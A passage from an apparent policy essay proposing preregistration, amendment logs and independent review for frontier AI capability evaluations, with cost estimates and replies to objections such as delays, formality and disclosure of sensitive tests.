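The safeguards apply as soon as the score passes the mark, without waiting for the reviewer's signature. The reviewer guards against a false alarm by confirming that the tasks were broken and that the repair didn't make them easier than planned. If the team had wanted to drop the six tasks and choose a new mark, the reviewer and an outside body would have had to sign before that result could count. A company without an outside body could use its board's safety committee.

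If the developer will compare the new model with older models that ran in the same faulty sandbox, it should rerun the six tasks on those models too.

### What the rule would cost

The extra compute an amendment requires depends mainly on how much of the evaluation the team has to repeat. Rerunning six tasks adds 12% to a 50-task evaluation, and starting again after 30 tasks adds 60%. A bridging run can take far more, because it may need about 600 attempts under each protocol, equal to 12 complete runs of the 50-task test. Few changes justify that much compute, so it will often be better for a developer to keep running the original protocol alongside the new one and report both scores.

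None of the proposals gives a figure for staff time, so any estimate is a guess. Suppose five people work on an evaluation for two weeks, or 400 hours. They make five substantive changes that take half an hour each to write up, and two of these also need an hour each of the reviewer's time. One decision-changing amendment takes three people half a day each. Handling the changes then takes 16.5 hours, or about 4% of the time spent on the evaluation.

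A project with more changes would need more time. If each of the 147 entries in *When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change* had taken 15 minutes, the log alone would have taken about 37 hours. Software should therefore record clerical changes automatically. Carro and colleagues suggest using a version-control system such as GitHub to track how an evaluation changes.

Writing the plan also takes time, though teams would have to do much of this work later anyway. *Reproducibility* (2025) cites research in which scientists said preregistration can add stress and lengthen projects. They still considered it worthwhile and recommended it.

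### Objections

A reviewer who answers within a working day should seldom hold up a release, even when a company has only a few days to test a model. The rule lets the team run a new version of the test while it waits, and there is usually some time for review between the last test and the decision. The AI Security Institute says its quickest tests take a few days, but the whole process takes one to two weeks with quality checks and reporting. Review does cause a delay when a reassuring result depends on a late amendment, but that is also when a second opinion is most useful.

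A rule might also discourage people from improving their prompts, because leaving a prompt alone never creates a log entry. This is the main reason to require only a record when a change adds elicitation. To limit the extra false alarms this allows, the team should repeat its best method on fresh tasks, so that the people judging the result can decide how much weight to give the original high score. The rule also can't make an unwilling team look for better prompts, so the plan needs to set a minimum effort, and the reviewer should check that the team met it before signing any rule-out.

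The objection that the log will become a formality is harder to answer, because medical journals often didn't enforce their rules on disclosing changed outcomes. *Frontier Lag* keeps its smaller deviations in a time-stamped register, but readers have to request it. Labs could make the log harder to ignore by having an outsider check a random sample of entries against the computer records each year. They could also publish how many requests the reviewer refused. A year with no refusals would be a good reason to look at the requests, though it wouldn't prove that the reviewer was approving everything automatically.

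Publishing the log could reveal sensitive tests. Even from a redacted entry, an attacker might learn that the model did unexpectedly well at a particular task. The developer can name only the task's broad field, such as biology, and delay the entry until safeguards are in place. METR allows redactions in its template but still requires capability reports within two weeks of internal approval and commercial release. The public would have to trust the developer about whatever it withheld, so an outside reviewer with the right clearance should read the full log.

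A company could also get around the rule by writing a plan too vague to break. The best defence is to test the plan before the model arrives. The reviewer could invent three sets of scores and ask two people, separately, to use the plan to draw a conclusion from each. If they disagree, the plan isn't specific enough.

A plan can be specific even about models that don't exist yet. Thomas and colleagues committed to testing mid-tier conversational models from four named companies, released after the plan's time stamp and listed on a particular website, excluding "mini" and "lite" versions, so anyone could work out which model they had to test next. The AI Security Institute writes down the headline statements it expects to make, and a developer could do this for both possible outcomes.

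Companies will sometimes want to use their judgment to set aside an alarming score, and sometimes they should. Doing so has the same effect as raising the pass mark, so the rule should treat it as a decision-changing amendment. The company would have to write down why the score doesn't count, get the reviewer and the outside body to sign, and still publish the score.
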